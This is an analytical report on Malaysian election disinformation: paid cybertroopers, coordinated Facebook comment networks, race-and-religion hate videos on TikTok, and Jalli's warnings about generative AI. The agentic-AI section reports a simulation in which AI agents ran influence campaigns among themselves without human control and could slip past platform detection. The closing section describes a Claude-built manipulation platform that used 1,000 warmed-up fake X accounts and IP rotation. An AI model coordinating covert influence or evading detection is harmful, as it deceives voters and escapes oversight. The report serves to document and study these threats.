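# Nuurrianti Jalli on AI, TikTok and electoral disinformation in Malaysia

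## Jalli's work, Malaysian elections and paid cybertroopers

Nuurrianti Jalli is a Malaysian scholar of media and technology who studies online propaganda in Southeast Asia, especially around elections. She earned a doctorate in mass communication from Ohio University in 2017 and taught at Northern State University in South Dakota, according to an early biography from ACPC. She later worked at Oklahoma State University and held a visiting fellowship at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. Her author page on Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, lists her as an associate professor at Sunway University in Malaysia. Her work on Malaysia includes a study of race-and-religion content on TikTok in the 2022 general election and a contribution to the book *Malaysia's 2022 General Election*. *Fortifying the Ballot* (2024), a policy paper she wrote with former health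 minister Khairy Jamaluddin, called for an independent fact-checking body and limits on the use of AI in campaigns. In a more recent commentary, *Two Anwars on the Ballot?*, she urges Malaysia to regulate AI-assisted campaigning before the next general election.

Jalli warns that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) will make political propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and harder to trace. People are already paid to produce such propaganda in Malaysia, where parties compete heavily on ethnicity and religion.

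### Parties, voters and the election calendar

Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay as, among other things, a Muslim, so ethnicity and religion overlap by law. At the 2020 census, Malays and other groups with indigenous status, together known as Bumiputera, made up about 69 percent of citizens, Chinese Malaysians about 23 percent and Indian Malaysians about 7 percent. The constitution also grants Malays a special position, and the fear of losing it is an old campaign theme. Mustaffa (2022), in *Rage Clicks, Hatebomb and the New World Order*, described how Malay politicians have for decades exploited a siege mentality to win votes in the Malay heartland. In this narrative, Chinese Malaysians are guests who refuse to accept Malay primacy.

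Three coalitions matter here. Barisan Nasional (BN), built around the Malay nationalist party UMNO, governed from independence until 2018, at first as the Alliance. Pakatan Harapan (PH) is the multi-ethnic coalition of the current prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. It includes Anwar's party, PKR, and the Democratic Action Party (DAP), which draws most of its support from Chinese voters. Perikatan Nasional (PN) is the Malay-Muslim coalition that includes the Islamist party PAS. PAS has directed much of its criticism at the DAP. Mustaffa reported that after the 2022 election, the PAS leader called the DAP's people "parasites" and PAS campaigners portrayed them as pro-communist.

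Anonymous accounts also use the hashtag #13Mei as a threat that the riots of 13 May 1969 could happen again if the wrong people take power. Malays and Chinese clashed in Kuala Lumpur days after an election in which the ruling Alliance lost ground but kept office, and hundreds of people died. The authorities still strongly discourage discussion of the riots.

It spread most widely after GE15, Malaysia's 15th general election, on 19 November 2022. Parliament had lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 and made registration automatic, so the roll grew from about 15 million voters in 2018 to about 21 million. Most seasoned observers expected the youngest voters to favour PH, but according to Mustaffa, many of them swung to PN. PAS won 49 of the 222 seats, its biggest gain ever, according to Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia*. No coalition won a majority, which gave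 the country its first hung parliament. The King consulted the other royal rulers and on 24 November appointed Anwar, who formed a government with PH's old enemy BN. The #13Mei videos went viral on TikTok between the election and Anwar's appointment.

Malaysian election campaigns are short, which leaves very little time to find, check and answer a false story. Candidates for GE15 filed their papers on 5 November 2022, and the country voted two weeks later.

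Six states held elections on 12 August 2023. Loh (2023), in *Increased Cybertrooper Activity in Malaysia's State Elections*, saw more paid political posting than before. Three more states voted in 2026. BN and PH were the main rivals in Johor on 11 July and in Negeri Sembilan on 1 August, although both belonged to Anwar's federal government (CNA, *Johor state election set for Jul 11*, 2026). In Johor, BN won 48 of the 56 seats and PH fell from 12 seats to eight (CNA, *Johor polls*, 2026).

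Melaka's election followed on 14 November. BN and PN worked as partners and won 24 of the 28 seats. PH kept four, all DAP seats in Chinese-majority towns, and Anwar's political secretary lost to a PN candidate, according to AsiaOne's *Setback for Anwar's coalition as BN-PN sweeps 24 of 28 seats* (2026). Kamarulzaman (2026), in *All you need to know about Malacca polls results*, attributed the result to a wave of "Malay unity". The political analyst Syaza Shukri told him that scandals mattered little to conservative Malay voters compared with the prospect of a united Malay leadership, given the talk of threats to Malay-Muslim rights.

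So the theme that Jalli studied in 2022 remains as powerful as it was then, and the next general election, GE16, must take place before February 2028. The Star's *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar* (2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 Anwar suggested a date shortly before or after National Day, 31 August 2027.

### How a cybertrooper operation works

A cybertrooper is a person, often paid and usually anonymous, who posts online to promote a political client or attack its rivals. The researchers Pauline Leong and Benjamin Loh, whose work Sunway University summarises, trace cybertroopers back to the 2008 general election. Independent bloggers, many of them former journalists, had influenced the campaign, and the government suffered losses. It then worked to win over bloggers who had criticised it, and those it recruited became the first cybertrooper teams.

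Other parties took up the practice. Loh also led an EU report on cybertroopers. *Political will needed to hold cybertroopers accountable, says researcher* (Kwan, 2022) reports that it suggested most parties on both sides of politics used them. Loh said that none of Malaysia's three governments since 2018 had come close to legislating against the practice because every party finds cybertroopers useful.

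**Who pays, and how much?** The most detailed account of the money comes from a criminal court. In September 2020 Rizal Mansor, a former aide to Rosmah Mansor, the wife of the former prime minister Najib Razak, gave evidence at Rosmah's corruption trial. He testified that Rosmah had handed him RM100,000 in cash every month from 2012 to 2018 to run a team that would watch social media and counter bad news about her. The Malaysian Insight reported the rates: RM5,000 a month for each of three or four team leaders, RM3,000 for each of 12 to 15 bloggers, and RM1,500 to RM2,000 for each of about 30 people who worked on Facebook. (At the exchange rate of late 2022, RM2,000 was about $440.)

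These figures roughly add up. Free Malaysia Today's *Cyber troopers paid RM3,000 monthly to counter negative reports, says Rosmah's ex-aide* counts the team leaders among the bloggers. If so, the wage bill comes to between RM87,000 and RM113,000 a month, a range that includes the RM100,000 allocation. But every figure comes from one witness, who had reason to be helpful because the prosecution had dropped corruption charges against him in return for his testimony. He had no receipts. Rosmah's lawyer accused him of paying the team "bits and pieces" and keeping much of the money, which he denied. The rates are best treated as a plausible but unaudited insider account.

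Pay seems to have changed little since. In 2026 the Malay-language newspaper *Kosmo! Ahad* interviewed people in the business, and Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* summarised the interviews. A man whom the paper identified only as Nazri, aged 45, said an ordinary operator earned about RM2,000 a month, this time by bank transfer. That is the top Facebook rate from the trial, and not far above the minimum wage of RM1,700. Nazri said state-level chiefs could earn RM5,000 to RM10,000.

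Nazri described a hierarchy of central coordinators, state chiefs and ordinary operators. Coordinators with party links use WhatsApp and Telegram groups to share strategy with the teams, set targets and hand out comment templates. Operators follow the news, post content that fits the day's messaging and attack opponents when instructed. They often use ready-made fake accounts that come with a password and some followers.

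Some of the work is casual. A younger man told the paper that he earned RM100 to RM200 for joining a livestream for an hour or two and filling the chat with praise and fake customer reviews. His example was commercial, but the same kind of work can also promote politicians.

All of this relies on readers mistaking the number of accounts for the number of people, so that one person who posts an opinion from ten accounts looks like ten voters. Researchers call a false identity of this kind a sockpuppet. Astroturfing is the wider practice of coordinated posting by a few actors to fake broad public support. Operators don't need to argue well, or even reach many people directly. Ross Tapsell, who studies Southeast Asian digital media at the Australian National University, told Malaysiakini that people who check the comments under a post usually read only the first five or ten. A small team can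 write that many, but the comments have to sound natural. A third interviewee in the *Kosmo! Ahad* report, aged 24, warned that readers grow suspicious of comments that sound too formal.

The same arrangement hides the client, because orders pass through intermediaries and private chat groups before fake accounts post the comments. At the Rosmah trial, her lawyer put it to Rizal that the cash had come from the Prime Minister's Office and not from Rosmah personally. Rizal, who collected the money every month, answered that she had handed it to him but that he could not confirm where it came from. A researcher who sees only the comments knows much less about who paid for them. The text alone also doesn't show whether a commenter was paid, since volunteers and employees may post the same party slogan.

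### Meta and the police, 2022

Platforms can see more than outsiders can because they hold data about logins, devices and payments. In August 2022, three months before GE15, Meta announced that it had removed a Malaysian network of 596 Facebook accounts, 180 Pages, 11 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts. About 427,000 accounts followed one or more of the Pages. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described the network as a troll farm, a group of operators working from a shared location. They were busiest on weekdays and took lunch breaks. They posted memes in Malay that supported the government at the time and accused its critics of corruption, and they presented some of their Pages as independent news outlets. They spent around $6,000 on advertising.

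Meta found the network through a tip from researchers at Clemson University, who had at first suspected that a small part of the activity came from China. Meta concluded instead that there were "links to the Royal Malaysia Police".

The police immediately rejected this in a statement, which The Star reported in *PDRM rubbishes allegations, says no link to pro-govt troll farm* (2022). A month later, the police chief repeated the denial and said the force's commercial crime department was looking into the matter, according to The Vibes' *Police still investigating Meta's report on pro-govt troll farm, says IGP* (2022).

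Meta had access to evidence that nobody else had, and no obvious reason to antagonise a national police force. But it did not specify in its entry on Malaysia what the links were, and they could be anything from an official programme to a few officers using office computers. The removal is good evidence that someone ran an organised pro-government operation, but weaker evidence about who ordered it.

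### The 263-account network

Three years later the news portal Malaysiakini tried similar work from the outside, using public comments on Anwar's official Facebook page. It published its *Investigation* on 30 September 2025, and the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth reproduced the text the same day (*Investigation*, 2025). The reporters identified at least 263 accounts that worked together to praise the prime minister. Over three months these accounts wrote nearly a quarter of the comments sampled from Anwar's posts.

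The accounts' wording is one of several kinds of evidence that they were coordinated. They shared phrases such as "bukti kerajaan Madani" ("proof that the Madani government…", after Anwar's governing slogan) and lines about the RM1,700 minimum wage. Their vocabulary was also much narrower than that of the page's ordinary users.

In an analysis of more than 6,000 comments, the network's activity peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings and dropped sharply at weekends, while ordinary users were most active in the evenings and at weekends. The accounts also fell into 27 clusters whose members often posted within the same ten minutes.

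None of these signs is conclusive alone. Party supporters often repeat party slogans, and two admirers who get an alert whenever Anwar posts will sometimes comment within the same ten minutes without coordinating. The weekday pattern is harder to explain this way, though it would also fit party staff who comment as part of an ordinary job. The signs are persuasive because they occur together, in the same accounts, for months. Malaysiakini addressed the rival explanation in a separate article on method, *Deception and data*, about the need to distinguish a centrally run campaign from the work of passionate supporters.

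Jalli was one of the outside experts who reviewed the findings, which came from Malaysiakini's own data and analysis. She called the patterns "a strong indication of astroturfing", in which a small organised group tries to look like a broad movement, and said that this affects how citizens interpret online debate. The strength of her claim seems right. Loh, who also reviewed the material, called the operation "lazy and clearly lackadaisical" and said that cybertroopers before 2018 varied their posts far better. The repetition he criticised also made the network easy to find, and a more careful team might have escaped notice.

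The reporters identified one operator as the communications director of PKR's youth wing in the small state of Perlis. His account used the shared phrases and on 23 July posted six comments on five different posts in under two minutes. He told the portal that he was "a party man, not a cybertrooper" and commented on his own initiative. The data count against his claim that he acted on his own initiative, but they do not show that anybody paid him or that his party gave him orders. The Prime Minister's Office denied any knowledge of the network and said that neither the government nor the party had directed or funded it. It attributed the comments to individuals exercising their freedom of expression.

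Meta disagreed with Malaysiakini, saying it had so far found no evidence of a breach of its policy on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". The portal had sent Meta a 12-page dossier that singled out 13 accounts. According to Malaysians Must Know the Truth's *No sign of policy violations on Anwar's FB page, says Meta* (2025), the owner of one of these accounts claimed to be a university student in one comment and a professional with experience of foreign investors in another, while the account's public profile described an engineer.

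Part of this dispute may be about definitions. Meta reserves that label for operations "in which fake accounts are central". A network of real party members who paste from a common script could be astroturfing in Jalli's sense without meeting Meta's definition. That would not account for the engineer who was also a student, but it would explain how both sides could report honestly on the same comments and still disagree.

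By the time Malaysiakini published its investigation, 76 of the 263 accounts had become inaccessible, including 11 of the 13 in the dossier. It could not establish whether Meta or the operators had removed them, and argued that either answer pointed to inauthentic activity. The disappearances are suggestive, but that conclusion goes too far, because someone who learns that reporters are asking about their comments may well delete an account out of embarrassment.

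In November 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that Malaysians should accept Meta's finding of no "abnormal activity", and that the government would take no action against Malaysiakini, which stood by its story, according to Malay Mail's *Teo Nie Ching* (2025). Nobody outside Meta has the login and payment data that might identify a client, so it is still not known who, if anyone, paid for the comments.

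The investigation also did not measure any effect on votes. A quarter of the sampled comments is a large presence on one politician's page, but it measures only what visitors could have read. Finding out how many read the comments, believed them or voted differently because of them would take a different kind of study. PH's heavy losses in Johor and Melaka the following year do not show whether the comments had an effect, since nobody knows how the coalition would have fared without them.

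## Race and religion on TikTok in the 2022 and 2023 elections

Jalli's main evidence on Malaysian elections comes from TikTok. Most of its Malaysian users were under 30 in 2022, so it was an obvious place to look for the new young voters.

### How Jalli counted hateful videos

Jalli searched TikTok for videos posted between 1 November and 15 December 2022. The search terms included the Malay and English abbreviations for the election ("PRU 15" and "GE15"), the names of coalitions and parties, and the names of a few leaders, among them Anwar, Abdul Hadi Awang of PAS and Lim Guan Eng of the DAP (Jalli, The Conversation, 2023). The search produced 2,789 videos, and after cleaning the data, Jalli analysed the 679 with more than 1,000 views and judged 373 of them hateful. Jalli (2024), in *Disinformation and hate speech*, adds that 264 of the 373 contained ethnoreligious hate speech against non-Malays,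 particularly people of Chinese descent.

Of the videos Jalli analysed, 55 percent were hateful, and about seven in ten of those attacked non-Malays. Jalli left out 2,110 of the 2,789 videos. If none of the omitted videos was hateful, the share across all the videos would be 13 percent, which is the minimum. If one in ten was hateful, the share would be 21 percent.

Neither figure is a rate for TikTok as a whole, because the search terms select political videos and the 1,000-view threshold selects popular ones. Angry videos may well collect views faster than dull ones. The threshold makes sense for a study of what people watched, but it means the sample cannot show that half of Malaysian election videos were hateful.

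The search terms may also have affected the balance between languages. Jalli lists Malay and English abbreviations and names in Roman letters, but no terms in Chinese characters, so the search could easily have missed videos captioned only in Chinese. Hate speech against non-Malays may have been far more common, in line with the count, but the search was also more likely to find it.

The other 109 hateful videos are harder to describe because the abstract mentions attacks based on gender and sexuality without counting them. Chinese-language attacks on Malays and Islam presumably belong in this group too. Neither the abstract nor the article explains how Jalli decided which videos were hateful, or whether a second person checked the decisions.

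The label for the 373 videos varies. Jalli calls them "hate speech" in the abstract and "hateful narratives and propaganda" in the article. In *Misinformation, bias*, Jalli and Idris (2023) describe evidently the same group, "nearly 400" of 2,789 videos, as "black propaganda", meaning misleading content shared to confuse the public or damage reputations. These labels aren't equivalent, since a sincere insult may mislead nobody and a lie about a party's budget may not be hateful. The safest reading is that Jalli found 373 popular videos objectionable on at least one of these grounds.

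### What the videos contained

The hateful content in Malay mostly targeted non-Malays, while the Chinese-language content focused on Malays and Islam. Jalli and Jamaluddin describe some videos that called Chinese candidates communists and told Malays that voting for them would harm the community. Other messages, circulated within the Chinese community, warned that votes for non-Chinese candidates could endanger Chinese Malaysians.

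Jalli's individual examples are from the campaign. On 7 November a user told Malay Muslims, in text on a video, that their religion forbade them to vote for PH. The next day another user accused the DAP of sympathising with communism. A video from 11 November, with over 16,000 views, showed DAP supporters insulting PAS's religious scholars.

The coding must have been difficult, as the communism video shows. The accusation is false and has an ethnic undertone in Malaysia, where most of the communist guerrillas of the 1940s and 1950s were Chinese. But its explicit target is a party. A stricter coder might have counted it only as disinformation and arrived at a lower total for hate speech.

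In a later study, *Platforming Threatoric on TikTok*, Mohamad Jamil looked more closely at how such videos work. He analysed 60 from GE15, collected between 5 and 24 November and chosen because they played on ethnic and religious fears. One shows a calm night view of Kuala Lumpur, set to a melancholy pop song, with text warning that 13 May 1969 is "otw" ("on the way") if PH takes the country. In another, a young woman warns her peers about the DAP in front of a page fabricated to look like part of the party's website, with a call to abolish the Bumiputera.

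Other creators used real footage. One took a speech in which Anwar told a crowd that Malaysia also belonged to its Chinese and Indian citizens, and presented the applause as proof that Malays were losing their country. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would find little to correct in the clip, because the distortion is in the caption and editing.

### The 13 May videos and the hung parliament

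The best-known hashtag in Jalli's material, #13Mei, appeared alongside #BangsaMelayu ("Malay race") and #KetuananMelayu ("Malay supremacy"). According to Jalli and Jamaluddin, people used these tags to call for a second racial clash if the DAP or non-Malays in general came to power.

The hung parliament made this threat timely. PH had won the most seats, but for five days nobody knew who would govern. The threat began "if PH forms the government", and party leaders and the King were about to decide whether PH would. The wait also recalled the days after the 1969 election.

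The timing of the videos fits this explanation. The Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ), a Malaysian free-expression group, monitored social media throughout the election. In its report, *Social Media Monitoring of Malaysia's 15th General Elections*, Hamzah, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found that the wave of 13 May videos began late on polling day and tapered off after 24 November, when Anwar took office. The first posts blamed the DAP for the 1969 riots. Later posts showed weapons, and a few users brandished weapons themselves and told Malays to stand up to non-Malays.

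### Who was behind them?

In The Conversation, Jalli attributed the videos to neo-nationalists and "alleged cyber troopers" associated with PN, which the article called the ruling government. (PN had ministers in the outgoing cabinet, but the prime minister was from UMNO.) Jalli's later descriptions don't mention PN. The 2024 abstract refers to "Malay ultra-nationalists", and *Holding Social Media Companies Accountable for Enabling Hate and Disinformation* (Jalli, 2024) refers only to "seemingly Malay users". The later wording is closer to what the evidence supports.

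The videos called for a PN government, and Hamzah and colleagues thought the effort looked well coordinated and paid for. Jalli and Idris classed 97 of the nearly 400 propaganda videos as astroturfing, though their article doesn't explain how these were identified. Several 13 May videos also carried TikTok's "Paid Partnership" label.

Hamzah and colleagues say in one passage that the label proves sponsorship, but elsewhere only that it suggests somebody commissioned the videos. The weaker claim is better because creators usually add the label themselves, and a teenager could do so as a joke.

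Better evidence of payment comes from Ooi Kok Hin, a researcher who followed the campaign in five states and wrote about it in December 2022 for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Ooi reported that TikTok had removed three racially charged videos after the election and that all three involved payment, either to the creators for political content or by certain accounts to promote the videos. TikTok Malaysia refused to disclose who had paid.

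Hamzah and colleagues also mention allegations that PN had hired professionals to coordinate the posts, citing Ooi's commentary. But in it Ooi wrote only that PN relied more than its rivals on third parties, some of them sponsored, and did not connect PN to the three videos.

Much of the similarity between videos may also have an innocent explanation because, as Mohamad Jamil points out, TikTok encourages people to reuse one another's soundtracks and formats. Even two hundred near-identical videos may just reflect a trend, so they are less suspicious than near-identical comments on a Facebook page, like those in the Malaysiakini investigation. Somebody paid for at least a few racial videos, and PN stood to gain from them, but the claim that PN ordered or financed the wave of videos remains an allegation.

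### Why so much stayed online

TikTok had rules against hate speech and had announced before the election that it would not accept paid political content. In a statement quoted by Marketing-Interactive, it said it had zero tolerance for hate speech and had quickly removed 13 May videos that broke its guidelines. But Dzafri (2022) reported in *This is why racially charged GE15 content on TikTok isn't moderated* that on 22 November, three days after the vote, a search for "13 Mei" still produced videos that threatened violence with weapons.

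The authorities summoned TikTok, and Jalli writes that the company then removed "thousands" of posts. Nain, in a profile of Malaysia's media for the Reuters Institute, cites the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, who put the number at 1,126 provocative videos. The figures may differ because Jalli's total includes other posts and automatic blocks. The removals still missed a good deal. Two of Jalli's examples, the religious ban on voting for PH and the accusation of communism, were still up on 15 March 2023, and some of the propaganda videos remained in June.

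Jalli's main explanation is that people often posted in local languages and dialects. Automated systems handle these badly, and moderators who know them cost money. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the communism video, as Jalli notes, was in standard Malay. The July 2024 paper also cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University, who submitted 20 ads with false or misleading election claims to several platforms before the 2022 US midterms. TikTok failed to catch 90 percent of them, though they were in English and Spanish.

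Dzafri's article suggests two other causes. An unnamed person "close to the matter" said that many of the videos were too vague to break TikTok's rules. A man who shows a weapon and says "Wake up, Malays" has not specified whom he means to hurt or how, but Malaysian viewers who knew what happened in 1969 would understand him. The same person said that human moderators looked only at videos that TikTok's system had flagged, so nobody reviewed the ones it missed.

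This is one anonymous account, but it explains why videos stayed up after news outlets had reported them, which language alone does not explain. Hiring more Malay speakers would help with dialect, but it would do little about a threat that the rules allow.

### The wider count

CIJ's monitoring covered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as well as TikTok, and its results look much milder than Jalli's. Between 20 October and 26 November 2022, software used 544 keywords to collect posts from and about selected politicians, parties, media outlets, agencies and influencers. Trained monitors, mostly university students, then graded each message on a four-level scale. The final dataset contained 99,563 messages.

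| Level | Meaning | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreement or inoffensive language | 81,763 | 82.1% |
| 2 | Offensive or discriminatory | 17,656 | 17.7% |
| 3 | Dehumanising or hostile | 105 | 0.1% |
| 4 | Incitement or a call for violence | 39 | 0.04% |

Jalli and Jamaluddin use the total to show the scale of the hate speech problem, and point out that it had nearly doubled from 55,000 in an earlier, longer round of monitoring from 16 August to 30 September. The daily average rose even more, from about 1,200 messages to about 2,600. But the total counts messages about sensitive subjects, and more than four in five were inoffensive. The earlier round was also a pilot to test the software, with 24 monitors instead of 54. The comparison shows that Malaysians discussed race, religion and royalty much more during an election campaign than before it, but not that hate speech doubled.

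CIJ's results also do not contradict Jalli's. Most of the messages CIJ monitored were comments and mentions by ordinary users, whereas Jalli studied popular videos. Only 993 of the messages came from TikTok, which limited automated access to its data. The monitors therefore also searched TikTok by hand and found 35 videos at Level 3 and four at Level 4. They recorded only severe cases, so these numbers cannot be used to calculate a rate either.

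CIJ had fifteen of its monitors grade the same samples and reported an agreement score of 0.459, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CIJ called this moderate and good enough for such a complex subject. It is good enough for the broad picture, but it leaves plenty of doubt about the grades given to individual posts. It is also a reason for caution about any study that does not report such a test.

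CIJ attributed only 2.6 percent of the messages to bots or cybertroopers and concluded that these had no significant effect on the discussion. Ordinary users amplified hateful messages the most. On religion, the suspicious accounts seemed mainly to favour BN. However, most of this activity was on Twitter, and the monitors found it hard to tell genuine accounts from fake ones, so the finding is weak evidence of who was behind the TikTok videos.

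Ooi's account shows that much of the parties' TikTok activity was ordinary campaigning. DAP and PKR candidates travelled with videographers who edited clips in the car between stops. The most successful pro-PH creator, Jason Yew, posted short, subtitled extracts from rally speeches, and his videos drew 36 million views between 5 and 18 November. PN benefited from fan accounts that posted three or four times a day and from endorsements by influencers who did not usually discuss politics. One video giving five reasons why young people chose PN passed two million views, from an account with only a few thousand followers. TikTok recommends videos to people who don't follow the creator, which means that many small accounts can do as well as a few famous ones. This also makes the platform attractive to anyone who wants to hide a campaign among amateur posts.

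### The 2023 state elections

At the launch of CIJ's GE15 report, CIJ director Wathshlah Naidu predicted that politicians would again use race and religion as weapons in the six state elections due by August 2023, according to Asia News Network's *Malaysian polls in November saw surge of hate speech on social media*.

Jalli wrote less about Malaysia's 2023 state elections. Jalli's article with Ika Idris, a communication scholar at Monash University in Indonesia, came out on 29 June 2023, six weeks before the vote. It discussed GE15 and warned about Indonesia's election the following year, but did not mention the state elections. Monash republished it as *Time ticking for TikTok to review its policy* (2023) on 11 August, the day before voting, which could give the impression that it was about them. Jalli's July 2024 paper also takes its Malaysian example from 2022. Jalli does not appear to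 have published a dataset on the state elections, so the evidence about them comes from other researchers.

The Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ) repeated its monitoring for four weeks from 24 July 2023. *Race and Religion at the Forefront of PRN 2023 Politics* (2023) gives the first week's results. Of 18,721 posts, 85 percent were at Level 1 and almost all the rest were at Level 2. Only 25 posts reached Level 3, and four reached Level 4.

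About 15 percent of the posts were offensive in 2023, compared with 18 percent in 2022. The three-point gap means little, because the monitors often disagreed in 2022 and because the 2023 figure covers only the first week of the campaign, while the 2022 figure covers the whole campaign and the tense days after the vote. Naidu told the broadcaster VOA that offensive language had become normal (VOA's *Analysts* (2023)), which is consistent with the similar shares in the two elections.

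The subjects had changed a little. Former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad provoked arguments by claiming that Malaysia was a Malay country, not a multiracial one. Some young people urged Muslims to unite at the polls against a takeover by hostile unbelievers. A kiss between two male members of the British band The 1975, at a festival near Kuala Lumpur, set off a wave of anti-gay posts, many of which called for votes for PN.

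Loh and Sarah Ali, a doctoral researcher at Universiti Malaya, studied cybertroopers in the same elections, but on Twitter and Facebook, and found them on both sides. Accounts that favoured PH and BN, by then allies, were stronger on Twitter, where one posted a video of black water running from a kitchen tap as a preview of life in Selangor under PN. The video had three million views. PN's cybertroopers dominated Facebook and defended Muhammad Sanusi Md Nor, the combative chief minister of Kedah. The researchers inferred the presence of cybertroopers from the large number of anonymous and highly partisan accounts. They admit that paid accounts are hard to distinguish from devoted supporters, so their article is better evidence of how partisans behaved than of how many were paid.

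### Did TikTok win votes for PN?

PN won 74 seats in the 2022 general election and did well again in the August 2023 state elections, when it took every seat in Terengganu and 22 of 56 in Selangor, the richest state. PN was also good at using TikTok. Jalli writes only that badly enforced rules "could potentially impact the outcome of elections", and does not claim that TikTok caused PN's results.

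The 13 May videos almost certainly did not change the result of GE15. A few circulated during the campaign, but the viral wave began as voting ended. That wave may still have frightened people and put pressure on the politicians negotiating a government. Timing is also a problem for Jalli's wider count of 373 hateful videos. The search covered 18 days before polling day and 26 days after it, and neither the abstract nor the article gives the number of videos that appeared early enough to influence voters.

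Popularity on TikTok also did not reliably translate into seats. Yew drew 36 million views for PH, which still had disappointing results among young voters. Syed Saddiq had the highest TikTok engagement of the politicians CIJ monitored, but his youth party, MUDA, won a single seat. Teenagers were also a minority of the newly registered voters. Mohamad Jamil cites figures showing that only about 16 percent were aged 18 to 20.

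PN's gains also have other good explanations. Leong (2023), in *Political Polarisation Marked Malaysia's Recent State Elections*, emphasises the collapse of trust in UMNO. Its president, Zahid Hamidi, faced corruption charges, and after GE15 the party went into government with the DAP, having told its voters for decades to fear it. In a survey before the state elections, 39 percent of Malay respondents who had voted for BN said they were more likely to vote for PN, against 15 percent for PH. PN offered these voters a familiar Malay-Muslim platform without Zahid. In the rural north and east, PAS also presented voting as a religious duty, and Sanusi's use of the local dialect made him popular well beyond Kedah.

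These explanations do not rule out an effect from TikTok, because PN spread the same messages there. Leong describes videos in which PN supporters presented themselves as fighters for the faith and the campaign as a holy struggle. Loh and Ali believe that cybertroopers harden existing views and seldom change them. If the same is true of TikTok videos, their main effect may have been to bring out voters who already leaned towards PN. This is also a guess, and to test it, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after an election and know what they had watched in between.

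## How generative AI could change these operations, and the evidence so far

ChatGPT came out eleven days after Malaysians voted in GE15. In Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?*, published in July 2026, Jalli wrote that there was no evidence that generative AI drove the 13 May content on TikTok that election month. She argues that it could speed up similar operations in future.

### How the warning developed

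Jalli's early warnings were general. In *AI and Elections*, published by RSIS in February 2024, Jalli and Karryl Sagun-Trajano, who studies technology there, described a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged Americans from voting in the New Hampshire primary. They urged Southeast Asian governments to prepare for similar attacks but did not discuss Malaysian elections.

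Indonesia held an election that month, and ISEAS and an Indonesian pollster played deepfakes from the campaign to people in face-to-face interviews. Jalli and her ISEAS colleague Maria Monica Wihardja reported the results in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. One video showed Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, giving a speech in Arabic, and 28 percent of respondents believed the speech had taken place. Eighteen percent believed a fake audio recording of a party chairman scolding Prabowo's rival Anies Baswedan. People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe it.

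Another 14.5 percent believed a video in which the late president Suharto asked people to support Golkar. Some of them may have taken it for old footage, since Golkar was Suharto's party. Jalli and Wihardja called the effect on votes uncertain, and the survey could not have measured it, because someone can believe the Arabic speech was real and still vote as planned.

In September 2024, Jalli and Jamaluddin saw "no strong indication" that campaigns in Malaysia were using AI widely yet, but thought it highly likely that they soon would. By July 2026, Jalli was citing recent deepfakes of Anwar and of the King, Sultan Ibrahim, as evidence of a current problem. However, her claim about operations involving race and religion was still about what AI could do.

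### What would change at each step

An influence operation has to write its messages, produce enough of them, aim them at the right people and make them credible, all without exposing its client. Jalli has written about each of these tasks, some more directly than others.

| Step | The argument | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Prompts and templates speed up work that once took teams for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English audiences | Stated in 2026 |
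| Volume | AI content could overwhelm fact-checkers | Stated in 2024 |
| Targeting | AI can find a group's weak points in data and tailor messages to them | Stated in 2024 |
| Impersonation | Fake voices, images and personas create false trust | Stated in 2026 |
| Cost | An operation needs fewer people | Inferred from the point about teams |
| Tracing | The people behind an operation become harder to identify | Inferred, mainly from an article on AI agents |

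The hateful Malay and Chinese videos in Jalli's TikTok sample had opposite targets and presumably came from different people. With a language model, one operator who speaks neither language well could write the scripts for both.

In 2026, Jalli described operations using generative AI as "faster" but did not call them "cheaper". AI could also cut wage costs by reducing the number of writers a client needs, but that saving applies only to the writing. Someone still has to obtain accounts, maintain them and post from them, and human cybertroopers in Malaysia are not expensive.

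The inference that AI makes disinformation harder to trace takes more steps. *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* lists "disputed attribution" among the campaign problems that Malaysia's laws were not designed for, but Jalli doesn't write there that AI makes attribution harder. She comes closest to that claim in Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia*, another 2026 article with Wihardja. It concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision.

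Jalli and Wihardja argue that when AI agents coordinate a campaign among themselves, nobody is clearly accountable for it. They add that this kind of coordination can weaken existing defences, such as Meta's rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts. These defences mostly look for single accounts or for networks that behave in a fixed way, but agents can adapt.

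Jalli and Wihardja's main evidence is a University of Southern California simulation in which researchers had simple agents act as influence operators in an imitation of X (formerly Twitter). The agents promoted one another's posts without human control. This shows that agents can coordinate, but not that they could do so unnoticed on a real platform. Jalli and Wihardja concede that evidence of such propaganda in Southeast Asia "remains limited". Their argument is mainly about noticing an operation rather than tracing it to the people who ran it and paid for it.

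### The operation that Anthropic disrupted

The most detailed evidence from Malaysia appeared two months after Jalli's July article. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that somebody had used its model, Claude, to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The operators presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but their own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which it said had sold access.

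The operators loaded census data, electoral data and millions of voter records into a targeting system that covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They used it to profile voters along the country's most sensitive divisions: race, religion and royalty.

About 1,000 fake accounts on X simulated public engagement. The software "warmed up" each account by making it look real for a while before it joined a campaign, and kept changing its IP address to avoid detection. Users could set the number of artificial views for each target on a dashboard. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the prime minister's account, made in support of him.

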